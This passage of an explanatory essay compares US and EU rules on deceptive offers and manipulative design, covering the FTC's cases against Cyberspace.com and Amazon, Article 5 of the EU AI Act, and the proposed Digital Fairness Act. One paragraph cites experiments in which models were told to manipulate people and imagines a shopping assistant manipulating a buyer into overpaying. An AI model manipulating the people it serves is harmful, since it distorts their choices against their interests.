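"This course costs $40 a month after a free first month. We will charge your card until you cancel, which you can do online. Last year, 70 of every 100 members found a job within six months, compared with 68 of every 100 similar people who didn't join. We will take $30 off your seventh payment if you stay that long."

Stating both frames helps least here. "3 in 10 didn't" makes the course sound less impressive, but the comparison with non-members shows how little it may achieve. A member who stays for six months pays $200. If the course accounts for the whole difference of two jobs per 100 people, 100 such members pay $20,000 for two extra jobs, or $10,000 per job.

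A careful reader could fill in the second and third columns without help, but not the fourth. They can still ask about what is missing, such as how many people find a job without the course and what happens on day 31.

### Where American law draws the line

Under its 1983 policy on deception, the FTC has to show that the overall impression of an advertisement like this would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choice. It doesn't have to find a false sentence or prove that anybody was misled or lost money. It can use surveys of what people took an advertisement to mean, but when the implication is clear enough it can rely on its own reading, as it did with Kraft's cheese advertisements.

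Accurate small print doesn't make a misleading offer legal. Cyberspace.com posted people cheques for about $3.50, with a notice on the back saying that anyone who cashed one was agreeing to monthly charges for internet access. In 2006 a federal appeals court agreed with the FTC that this was deceptive. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 225,000 customers who were billed ever used the service, which is good evidence that most hadn't known they were buying it.

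The case against Amazon relied mainly on a stricter law for online subscriptions, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. It requires sellers to disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A seller who fails to do any one of these breaks the law, so the FTC doesn't have to measure how many people a confusing page misled.

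The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it had signed up millions of people for Prime subscriptions without proper consent and made it hard for them to cancel. Amazon employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the process.

In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Days later, during the trial, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. That sum included $1.5 billion for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. The settlement also required Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

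### The EU's AI Act and planned Digital Fairness Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, sets a much higher threshold. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if those techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

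Proving all of this could be difficult. In Google DeepMind's experiments, telling a model to manipulate people mostly added little to its influence, so a company could argue that its customers would have made the same choice anyway. The harm requirement also excludes many ordinary sales tricks. A shopping assistant that manipulates someone into paying $5 too much for a kettle hasn't done that person significant harm. It's less clear whether the ban applies if the assistant does this to a million people, since the ban also covers significant harm to a group.

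European consumer law is easier to apply. A 2005 directive treats accurate information as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and change their decision. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing this directive with the Digital Fairness Act, which would cover offline as well as online sales. The act isn't law yet. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not yet taken positions. Its rules would apply 12 months after the act came into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

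The proposal includes a general ban on online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It also has a blacklist of designs that would always be illegal. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the list includes false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. A free trial couldn't become a paid subscription unless the customer actively accepted, so the company in the invented advertisement would have to ask again on day 31.

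In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome a clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. This could matter for companion apps that make users feel guilty about saying goodbye, because the user may lose time without buying anything. Sibony and colleagues also welcome the Commission's new power to extend the blacklist, but they think it should apply to the whole list, including tricks sellers use in person, not only digital practices.

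| Rule | Evidence of effect that an authority needs |
|---|---|
| US ban on deception | The overall impression would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice |
| US law on online subscriptions | None, if the seller failed to disclose the terms, get consent or offer simple cancellation |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | The technique materially distorted a decision, or aimed to, and significant harm followed or was reasonably likely |
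| Digital Fairness Act, general ban (proposed) | The design is likely to deceive, manipulate or materially distort behaviour |
| Digital Fairness Act, blacklist (proposed) | None, if the design is on the list |

The choice of standard matters most when effects are small. Luguri and Strahilevitz found no detectable effect from messages urging people to act at once. An authority might well lose, then, if it had to prove that a false "only two left" message changed customers' decisions. Under a blacklist, it would only need to show that the shop had plenty in stock.
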